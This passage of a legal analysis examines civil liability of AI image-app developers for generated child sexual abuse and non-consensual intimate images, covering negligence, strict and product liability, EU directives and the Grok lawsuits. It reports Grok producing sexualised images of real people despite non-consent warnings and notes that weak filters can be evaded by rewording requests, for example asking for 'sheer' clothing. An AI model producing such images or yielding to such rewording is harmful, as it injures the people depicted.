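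The European Union has come closer to regulating safeguards directly. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political agreement to add systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images to the practices banned by the AI Act. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026. The Parliament's negotiating position exempted systems with effective safety measures against such images. Under that exemption, whether the ban covered a general model would depend mainly on how well those measures worked. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

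The EU's planned revision of its child sexual abuse directive, which would require member states to create criminal offences, is closer to section 46A. In 2025 the European Parliament supported criminalising AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse. "Primarily" is easier to prove than the "sole" intent Texas requires, but it still leaves out general models. The Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025 and was urging the EU to act (IWF, 2026).

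## Negligence when a third party commits the abuse

To get compensation, the girl in the example would have to sue the app company, even if a court had convicted it of a crime. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The girl would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury in fact and in law, and that negligence law compensates that kind of injury.

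### Duty

Tort law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. It therefore does not matter that the girl never used the app.

The company will probably reply that it had no duty to control a stranger. Many American courts look to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, for guidance. Under its section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) illustrate this with a man who hands his car keys to a friend he knows to be very drunk, which lawyers call negligent entrustment. Handing over the keys is careless in itself, even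 though the friend does the driving. The girl's complaint would similarly be about the company's own conduct, running a service that turns photographs of clothed people into sexual pictures.

Courts can still decide, as a matter of policy, that a whole class of defendants has no duty. Ramakrishnan quotes a comment on section 19 that gives the example of car dealers, who need not check that their customers have driving licences. The supplier of a general image model would ask for the same treatment, because a no-duty ruling would end the case before a jury considered the supplier's safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about this, as they have about gun makers. The negligence claims against xAI over Grok's images may give some courts an early chance to decide.

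The Constitution may also limit the duty. In *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh argues that a company probably couldn't be liable for negligently distributing accurate information that helps criminals, such as how to build a bomb. That objection is weaker here because the girl's picture is itself the unlawful material.

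### Breach and the Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's negligence depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of keeping someone aboard (B). Under this formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars still dispute this definition of negligence, but the formula shows what the two sides in a case would argue about.

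Suppose that in one year the app's users make 100 million lawful pictures and 400 abusive pictures of real people. A standard output filter, which checks each picture before the user sees it, would stop 360 of the 400. It would also block one lawful picture in 200, including some medical illustrations and swimwear advertisements. A strict filter would stop 36 of the remaining 40 abusive pictures but block far more lawful ones. Suppose also that each abusive picture causes $50,000 of harm and each blocked lawful picture causes a $2 loss. All these figures are invented.

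| Invented figures for one year | Adding the standard filter | Moving from standard to strict |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive pictures stopped | 360 | 36 more |
| Harm avoided (P × L) | $18 million | $1.8 million |
| Lawful pictures blocked | 500,000 | 4.5 million more |
| Value of those pictures | $1 million | $9 million |
| Cost of running the filter | $1 million | $0.5 million more |
| Total burden (B) | $2 million | $9.5 million |
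| Careless to leave it out? | Yes | No |

Because the app has many users, the expected number of abusive pictures replaces the probability. The company was careless to launch without the standard filter, but not careless to leave out the strict one. The second conclusion depends heavily on L, the harm done by each abusive picture. If that harm were more than about $264,000, leaving out the strict filter would be careless too, and a jury thinking about a recognisable nine-year-old might well choose a figure that high. The company should not be able to include in its burden the subscriptions it loses when customers leave because they can no longer make abusive pictures.

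Instead of either filter, the girl's lawyers could propose that the app refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. This would have stopped the neighbour and left nearly all lawful uses unaffected. A claimant who can point to a cheap and narrow precaution has a much better case than one who demands a perfect filter. Jurors seldom do the arithmetic. Under the California instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, they only have to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

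### Common practice in the industry

In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York ran into a gale, and two of the barges sank. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard a storm warning in time to take shelter, but most tug companies did not supply receivers. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held that this common practice did not excuse the owner. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what precautions are required.

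Common practice helps claimants more than defendants. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but treat following them as only some evidence of care. OpenAI, for example, has publicly committed to releasing generative models only after evaluating them for child safety. A company that launched an image app without that evaluation would struggle to explain why. Even if no company in the industry had blocked users from digitally undressing people in uploaded photographs, a jury could still find that all of them should have.

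This could change if courts treated developers as professionals, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* and some legal scholars suggest. In medical malpractice cases, courts mostly define reasonable care by doctors' customary practice. A similar rule for AI would let companies set their own standard, and a claimant could no longer rely on *The T.J. Hooper*. The comparison with medicine is weak at present because developers have no licensing system or long-settled body of practice.

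### Whether the carelessness made a difference

Under the usual test, described in Robertson (2009), a claimant must show that the injury would more likely than not have been avoided but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. Here the wrongful conduct is leaving out the filter rather than offering the app. Since the standard filter stops 90% of abusive pictures, it would probably have stopped the neighbour's. If it stopped only 40%, leaving it out would still have been careless by Hand's formula, but the girl would probably lose, because the neighbour's picture would more likely than not have got through anyway.

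Proof is harder if the company was careless in skipping a test. The girl would have to show that the test would have revealed the weakness and that the company would then have fixed it or held back the app. According to Ramakrishnan, the law professor Gabriel Weil expects this requirement to defeat many claims, because nobody can trace an output's cause through a model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof required when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed an inference of causation when an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened.

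The company might also argue that the neighbour would have used a rival app instead. That is usually a poor defence, since someone who causes an injury is not excused just because another person was ready to cause a similar one.

### When the user's crime breaks the chain

Under section 29 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook quotes, a careless person is liable only for harms that "result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Section 34 applies the same rule when another person's independent act also helped to cause the harm.

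To apply the rule, a court first asks why leaving out the filter was careless. It was careless because users would foreseeably make sexual pictures of real people. The neighbour did that, so his crime does not break the chain of causation. If it did, the company would escape liability because of the very event the filter was supposed to prevent.

Other consequences fall outside the rule. Suppose the girl's father finds the picture, drives off in a rage to confront the neighbour and hits a cyclist. The app company would not be liable to the cyclist, even though a filter would have prevented the injury, because companies don't install image filters to prevent road accidents.

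Many courts still use the older term "superseding cause" for a later event that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability. According to Open Casebook's comparison, the second and third Restatements reach much the same results. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), requires the defendant to prove that the third party acted later and in a highly unusual way, that the defendant had no reason to expect such conduct, and that the harm was of a different kind from what the defendant could have expected. The developer of an image model could hardly prove the last two points if someone used the model to make CSAM.

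State courts differ in emphasis. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) kept the doctrine of superseding cause for unforeseeable crimes, including reckless ones, in a case about teenagers who stole a taxi and hit a pedestrian. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024), in a case about a man hurt while helping a taxi driver, recounts an appeals court's reasoning that even an intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the expected risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from experts and AI companies make serious misuse foreseeable. But they add that "foreseeability" is flexible, and courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability for it seems unfair.

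A jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, gives the company a better argument on causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would accept that argument only for sophisticated attempts, so that a company cannot rely on the weakness of its own filter. *Operational Agency* (2026) takes a middle position, in which a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause but the developer may still share liability for building something so easy to exploit. When a filter is weak, users can be expected to get past it with simple requests, such as asking for "sheer" clothing. If an expert spent weeks defeating a strong filter, the company would probably win without arguing about causation, because it took reasonable care.

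Even if the chain of causation is unbroken, the company may not have to pay for the whole injury. In many states the jury divides responsibility between the wrongdoers and might assign most of it to the neighbour.

### Emotional injury

For many victims of abusive images, the greatest obstacle to a negligence claim is that their injury is purely emotional. The girl has no broken bones or damaged property. Courts have long worried about false claims and unlimited numbers of claimants, so they recognise a duty to avoid causing this kind of harm in only a few situations. Ramakrishnan mentions people who see a close relative killed, people whom the defendant put in physical danger, and special relationships such as that between an undertaker and a bereaved family. In one New Jersey case, vegetarians could not recover for their distress after a restaurant served them meat.

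He calls the result a "remedial black hole". His example is a model that behaves sexually towards a child user and causes severe distress. Under orthodox doctrine, the negligent developer owes that child no duty. The girl's position is worse because she never dealt with the company. If she never learns of the picture, she has no distress to sue over, even if strangers are sharing it.

There are several ways round the problem:

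- **Physical consequences.** If the girl harms herself or becomes physically ill, she has a bodily injury. She would still have to prove that the picture caused it.
- **More generous states.** In *Camper v. Minor* (1996), the Tennessee Supreme Court dropped the requirement of a physical injury. A claimant there needs expert evidence of serious emotional injury instead.
- **Activities likely to cause distress.** Section 47 of the Restatement allows claims where negligence in a particular activity is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. Running an app that can undress people in photographs seems a strong candidate.
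- **Other claims.** Intentional infliction of emotional distress and California's AB 621 do not depend on a physical injury, but the claimant must usually prove at least recklessness.

To fill the gap, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts impose a new duty on developers to take care not to release AI agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. A human illustrator who made the girl's picture to order would commit a crime, so the proposal could cover the app. But Ramakrishnan is mainly concerned with models that misbehave without being asked to by their users. He rejects a general duty not to enable other people's fraud, because it would expose a programming teacher to liability if a pupil turned to crime. The app company is more closely connected to the wrong than the teacher, because its model produces the unlawful picture. A court could therefore extend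 the duty to such a company without making every supplier of a useful tool liable.

### The case for strict liability

Some scholars would not require victims to prove carelessness. American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers don't bear the cost of the risks they impose on other people, and that liability would make them bear it. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that strangers, unlike customers, can't put pressure on a developer by switching to a competitor. The argument fits the girl's case well because she is not the developer's customer.

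Weil also thinks that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. In an AI case, it would probably ask whether the company used well-established safety practices, but not whether the company should have offered the feature. Strict liability would make the company consider both, and the court would not have to decide difficult technical questions about care.

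Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers keep only part of the benefit their models create. Suppose a model teaches a beginner to program so well that he learns to hack and steals money from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Making the developer pay would encourage it to make the model a worse teacher, which would hurt honest students too. The problem is harder with general-purpose models, because they have too many possible uses for a developer to foresee them all or easily insure against them all.

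Weil responds that governments should reward the benefits separately, with subsidies or prizes. But as Ramakrishnan points out, a general subsidy would not remove a developer's incentive to disable a useful feature that might lead to a lawsuit. No government is likely to design a separate subsidy for each feature. Ramakrishnan also disputes that negligence law ignores the decision to release a product. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

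The two also disagree about companies that cannot pay. If a company expects to lose everything in any large judgment, strict liability gives it little reason to reduce the damage further, whereas under a negligence rule it might avoid liability by taking extra care. Ramakrishnan's example involves trillions of dollars, but a small image app with several hundred victims could be in the same position. Weil would require developers of potentially dangerous systems to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand safeguards.

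For abusive images, Ramakrishnan's argument about lost benefits is strong for a general image model but weak for a function that undresses people in uploaded photographs, because strict liability confined to that function would discourage very little of value. He is open to a narrow form of strict liability for egregious failures. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also favour different rules for different applications and harms.

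Current strict liability proposals mostly address other harms. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design makes the developer liable only if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen the wrong, so it would not apply to the neighbour's case, where the wrong was intended.

The Future of Life Institute says victims cannot prove what happened inside a developer's laboratory, and this argument for the model bill does apply to the girl. Ramakrishnan would address the problem within negligence law by allowing a jury to infer carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned. A similar doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), already covers accidents that ordinarily happen only through negligence.

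However, a filter can miss abusive pictures even when the company has taken reasonable care, as in the invented example, where 40 a year got past the standard filter. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, makes a related objection to strict liability for defective products. If the purpose of a filter is to stop harmful content, every miss counts as a malfunction, and the company pays a "perfection tax" however good the filter is. A jury should need further evidence before it infers negligence, such as repeated failures or a request so blatant that any competent filter would have caught it.

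### "Knew or should have known" in sex-trafficking law

Congress has already applied a form of constructive knowledge to businesses that profit from sex trafficking. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1595, a trafficking victim can sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" had engaged in trafficking. The victim must still prove that the business took part in the venture.

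In *Doe #1 v. Red Roof Inns* (2021), women sued hotel franchisors over trafficking at their branded hotels. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking part in a venture means joining a common undertaking that involves risk and potential profit, and that collecting royalties from hotels where trafficking occurred was not enough.

The federal appeals court in Chicago was more generous to a claimant in *G.G. v. Salesforce.com* (2023). A girl whose trafficker had advertised her on Backpage sued Salesforce, which had sold Backpage business software and allegedly advised it on how to grow. The court let the case proceed by two votes to one. It was enough to allege that Salesforce had given Backpage continuing, tailored support and should have known that Backpage was engaged in trafficking, even if Salesforce did not know about the girl.

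Online platforms have a further defence in Section 230. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), victims and parents alleged that Reddit earned advertising income while users posted CSAM. Congress created an exception to Section 230 for trafficking claims in 2018, but the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the exception applies only if the platform's own conduct violates the criminal trafficking statute. That requires actual knowledge, so if Section 230 otherwise protects a platform, proving that it should have known is not enough. Salesforce could not rely on Section 230 in a similar case in Texas, because the claim did not treat it as the publisher of Backpage's advertisements.

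By analogy, a company that sells image generation to millions of customers on standard terms has not joined a venture with any of them. A developer that adapts its model for an undressing app and advises the app on finding customers looks more like Salesforce. But § 1595 would seldom help the victims of such an app, because sex trafficking requires a commercial sex act and a fabricated picture usually involves none; the neighbour, for example, did not traffic the girl. The statute could help if a trafficker used fabricated pictures to blackmail someone into prostitution and the victim sued a company that had worked closely with the trafficker.

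## Product liability for a model's design

The girl could also sue on the ground that the app itself was defective. This product liability claim would depend on what was wrong with the app, not on what anyone at the company knew or how carefully its staff worked. She would not need to find an email in which the chief executive worried about abuse, and the chief executive's sincere belief in the filter would not be a defense.

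The California Supreme Court established the modern form of this claim in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit the man using it. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that the court wanted manufacturers, not "injured persons who are powerless to protect themselves", to bear the cost of such injuries. American courts now recognise three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, where an item departs from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle; design defects, which affect every item; and missing or inadequate warnings. Since every customer of the image app uses the same software, the girl's case would mostly be about its design.

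### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, as when a kettle explodes. The test suits the girl's case badly because the consumer was the neighbour, and the app did what he expected. American courts let bystanders sue over defective products, but Ramakrishnan warns that a test based on consumers' expectations can defeat their claims. He cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their defect claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

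The risk-utility test gives the girl a better chance because the jury weighs the design's benefits against its dangers to everyone. The California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes lists the gravity and likelihood of the harm, the feasibility of a safer design, and that design's cost and other disadvantages.

These considerations are nearly the same as those in Judge Hand's formula for negligence. A company whose design balances them reasonably wins under either negligence or product liability, even though lawyers call product liability "strict". A California appeals court held in 1998 that a jury could not find the design of a Chevrolet Blazer sound and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently.

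The rules still differ in practice. In California, once the girl shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In New York, the burden stays with the claimant. The Restatement (Third) of Torts also generally requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.

A product liability claim also leaves out some of the company's failings. If a moderator ignored complaints about the neighbour, that was careless, but it was not a flaw in the software. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better for cases that combine design, testing and human monitoring, because a jury can judge the company's conduct as a whole. Many states let a claimant bring both claims, and the girl's lawyers would probably do so.

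### What a safer image app would look like

According to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, a claimant has to name a specific defect, such as the lack of a mechanism for refusing requests. Developers may answer that this kind of analysis does not fit generative AI. As the National Law Review describes their argument, nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming, so nobody can say which part the developer should have designed differently.

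That argument is stronger for a chatbot's advice than for the girl's picture. Her lawyers can point to the software around the model, which accepted a photograph of a child and a sexual request and returned an image without checking any of the three. They do not have to explain how the model's parameters produced the image, and they could propose several alternative designs.

| Alternative design | Effect on the neighbour's request | Cost to lawful users |
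|---|---|---|
| Refuse every edit of a real person | Stops it | Family portraits, red-eye removal and most other photo editing |
| Refuse nude or sexual edits of uploaded photographs | Stops it if the app recognises the request | Some medical and artistic work, and adults editing pictures of themselves |
| Require proof of identity and consent before such edits | Stops it unless he can fake the proof | Delay, and handing over an identity document or face scan |
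| Check each picture before showing it | Stops it if the filter recognises the picture | Lawful pictures that the filter blocks by mistake |

The first design is safe but would remove most of the app's value, so a jury would probably not consider it reasonable. The second is the girl's best proposal, as it would be in a negligence claim. The company could combine it with the third to allow sexual pictures of consenting adults, but a consent check should never allow sexual pictures of a child. The output filter works best as a second layer because it can catch pictures produced by innocent-looking requests.

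The girl also has to show that the alternative design would have prevented her own injury. She would have trouble showing this if the company's only failing was that it accepted requests from people who had not paid. The ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes* reports that xAI faces design-defect claims over Grok. According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, xAI said it had limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Payment makes a user easier to trace, but it does not show that the person in the picture consented.

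If the company adds a filter after the girl complains, that is some evidence that the filter was feasible earlier. US federal courts do not let a claimant use a later improvement to prove a defect, but she may use it to prove feasibility if the company disputes that. Her lawyers would also need the version of the app that made the picture. A company that updates its software every week may no longer have that version unless someone asks it to preserve a copy.

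If an app is sold only for undressing people, a version that refuses to undress anyone is a different product, not a safer design. The Restatement makes an exception for products with very little social value and a high degree of danger, such as an exploding novelty cigar, which lets a claimant argue that the whole product is unreasonable without proposing an alternative. Courts seldom accept this argument, but an undressing app that makes no attempt to check consent seems to fit the exception better than the cigar does.

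### Misuse, alterations and crimes

A company's responsibility extends beyond the uses it advertises. American courts expect carmakers to design for collisions because collisions are foreseeable, even though carmakers do not intend them. By the same reasoning, the supplier of an image editor has to consider that some customers will ask for sexual pictures of people they know.

The defence is stronger when someone has deliberately disabled a safety feature. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer despite evidence that the manufacturer knew about the alteration. The court thought that a maker who supplies a safe machine should not have to design against every customer determined to make it unsafe.

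The same court reached a different result in *Hoover v. New Holland* (2014). A 16-year-old girl lost an arm when her coat caught in a tractor-powered digger. An owner had removed the digger's broken plastic safety shield. The court upheld a verdict against one of the suppliers because the jury could find that the shield had been too weak to last through ordinary use, which made its absence partly the result of bad design.

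A jailbreak could fall under either decision. An expert who defeats a strong filter is like the factory that cut through the gate, while a filter that fails when a user simply rewords a request is more like the flimsy shield. The comparison with *Robinson* is imperfect for a hosted app, because the user changes only his request and the company can still repair the software, whereas the machine had left its maker's hands. If another business has retrained a downloaded model, the original developer has a much better alteration defence.

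The user's crime does not automatically defeat the claim either. It did in *Gaines-Tabb*, where the appeals court held that the bombers' conduct was an unforeseeable crime that broke the chain of causation. But the bombers put considerable effort into turning fertiliser into a bomb, while the neighbour only uploaded a photograph and typed a sentence.

### Whether an app or chatbot is a product

The girl can bring this claim only if the app is a product. Lawyers traditionally used "product" to mean tangible goods, and American courts have mostly refused to apply product liability to ideas, words and pictures. An image company will probably argue that its app is a service and that the girl's complaint is about a picture.

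The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations, some of them romantic or sexual, with characters on the company's app. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the app had caused his death. The company asked the court to dismiss her product liability claims, arguing that the app was a service, not a product.

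On 21 May 2025 the judge let the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas and expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, ways to report problems, and a way for users to exclude indecent content. The conversations might have harmed Sewell, but they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

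That reasoning would help the girl. Her injury comes from a picture, but she can say that the picture was possible only because the app would undress anyone in a photograph. The company could object that this makes the distinction meaningless, because any harmful output can be described as a failure to prevent that output. The objection has some force, but a court could answer it by asking whether the claimant has identified a feature the company could change, or a safeguard it could add, without reviewing the ideas in individual outputs.

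*Garcia* is a weak precedent. The judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the judge refused in July 2025 to allow an immediate appeal. Character.AI later settled, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), so the case will not produce a verdict on the alleged defects. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope.

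Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. A California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not, but it let the claimants sue for negligence. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms, SCOCAblog reports. A claimant can therefore challenge the design of software even in a court that does not consider it a product.

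The 2026 rulings in the cases against OpenAI have been less informative, because both were procedural and neither decided whether ChatGPT is a product. In February, the California Superior Court coordinated a group of lawsuits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). On 13 April, a federal judge ruled that a family's state-court suit was not a sufficient reason to dismiss its federal suit over a murder and suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

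AI companies continue to dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI made a similar argument in three suits over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, and added that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. That second argument resembles Volokh's point about accurate information, and neither would help the supplier of an image app.

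Even if a court accepted that the model is a product, the girl would still struggle to recover for emotional injury. The Restatement limits product liability to harm to persons or property, and many courts are as reluctant to compensate purely emotional harm in product liability cases as they are in negligence cases.

### Warnings and duties after sale

A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. Garcia's claim on this ground survived because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. But the neighbour already knows that he is asking for a sexual picture of a child, so he would learn nothing from a warning. It might frighten him into stopping, but the law on warnings is mainly about informing people of dangers.

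The girl could not have acted on a warning either, because she never used the app and did not know he was using it. KQED describes a similar allegation in a suit over Grok. One claimant, who is not alleged to be a user of X, was told that her father had been arrested on CSAM-related charges. She alleges that he had used Grok to alter images of her as a child.

Warnings are more useful between businesses. If a developer sells access to an image model and knows that the model readily undresses people in photos, it can warn the companies that build apps on it, and they can add a filter or choose another model. A developer that didn't disclose the weakness would be more exposed to a claim than one that did, but a warning does not excuse a dangerous design that the developer could reasonably have fixed.

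Under the Restatement, a seller must warn about a danger it discovers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Relevant factors include whether the seller can identify the people at risk and whether they could act on the warning. The seller usually has no duty to recall the product unless a government orders a recall or the seller starts one voluntarily. These rules assume that the goods have left the seller's control. The operator of a hosted app keeps that control, so a court has little reason to accept a warning in place of a repair.

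### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, and its recitals make clear that this includes AI systems that customers reach over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs earlier products, although a claimant might argue that a substantially changed version of an app is a new product. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity.

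A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, which helps the girl more than a test based on what the app's customers expect. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which the recitals extend to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of attention or the behaviour of children.

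An image company would argue that making CSAM is very different from a lapse of attention. The girl could reply that the directive also protects people against defects that others exploit. The company remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, and the recitals mention hackers who exploit a security weakness. An app that anyone can use to digitally undress a child arguably has a comparable weakness. European courts will have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect an image editor to block such requests, and they will probably say yes for blatant ones.

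The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several rules make this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.
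- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The AI Act's ban on systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images could support the second presumption, if courts treat the ban as a product safety requirement. In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and proving it is excessively difficult despite disclosure. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Good records of its tests and filters might allow it to do so, which gives it a reason to keep such records.

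The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner did not use professionally. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". An invasion of privacy or a purely financial loss is not enough on its own.

| Person shown in the picture | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A girl who develops diagnosed depression after classmates share the picture | She has a covered injury, but must still establish a defect and the causal link |
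| A woman who is humiliated but has no recognised psychological injury | She has no claim |
| A woman who loses her job but is not injured | She has no claim for the lost wages |
| A woman who cannot work because of a diagnosed trauma | She can claim lost wages as a consequence of the injury |
| A person who never learns of the picture | They have no psychological injury to claim for |

Someone with a covered injury can also recover for suffering only if national law allows it. The directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still defines a product as goods or electricity.

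### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 as a companion to the Product Liability Directive, would have helped some of the victims whom the latter leaves out. It applied to claims based on fault under national law, which can cover violations of privacy and other personal rights as well as physical and psychological injury.

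The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant refused, the court could presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care. The court would also presume that a company's breach had caused an AI system's output if a claimant established that the company had breached a duty intended to prevent the damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had harmed her. The company could rebut this second presumption by proving otherwise.

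In a claim over an ordinary image app, the benefit would have been modest. The app would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the first presumption would not have applied. The second would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove, and causation may be fairly easy to prove where a standard filter would have blocked the picture. The claimant would still have had to prove fault.

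In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A woman who suffers humiliation but no recognised psychological injury must now rely on national law without these presumptions. In Germany, for example, she could sue for a violation of her right of personality, and the courts can award money if the violation is serious.

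## The lawsuits over Grok's sexual images

Plaintiffs suing xAI have now brought most of the civil claims described so far. The company develops the chatbot Grok and deploys it through its own app and website and through X, a social network in the same corporate group. It can therefore see what users ask for and change its safeguards at any time. The lawsuits are separate from the criminal investigation in Paris, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

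### What happened on X

In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a complaint by the law firm Berger Montague on behalf of adults shown in the images, says that xAI opened Grok's image editing to every X user on 24 December. Anyone could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. Users asked Grok to show women in bikinis, then in transparent bikinis and sexual poses.

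On 8 January 2026 xAI restricted the feature on X to paying subscribers. About a week later it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people on X to put them in revealing clothing. According to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), xAI blocked users from generating such images only in places "where it's illegal". In early February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users warned it that the subjects did not consent.

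Many of the plaintiffs cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the Center analysed a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had generated, and scaled up the results. The Center estimated that users created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

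A random sample of that size gives a good estimate of the overall total. The figure for children is less precise, because it implies only about 100 such pictures in the sample, and chance could make it a fifth too high or too low. A bigger problem for the plaintiffs is that the categories are not legal ones. "Sexualised" includes people in swimwear, age is judged from appearance, and the estimate does not show how many of the adults were real people who had not consented. Berger Montague also cites the New York Times's more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both figures are good evidence of scale, but they do not prove that any particular picture was unlawful.

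### The fault each suit must prove

| Suit | Main claims | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair, New York, January 2026 | Defective design, public nuisance | None for the defect; usually intention or carelessness for the nuisance |
| Adults' class action, California, January 2026 | Defect, negligence, nuisance, defamation, use of the plaintiffs' likenesses | From none (defect) to knowing use of a likeness |
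| Minors' class action, California, March 2026 | Federal child-exploitation crimes, sex trafficking, negligence, defect, nuisance | Knowledge for most of the crimes; constructive knowledge for trafficking, plus taking part in a venture |
| Virginia and Oregon, November 2026 | Misleading claims about safeguards; in Oregon, also unconscionable trade practices | Wilfulness, if the states are to collect penalties |
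| Jess Asato, London | Misuse of private information, breach of data protection law | No proof of intent to cause harm |

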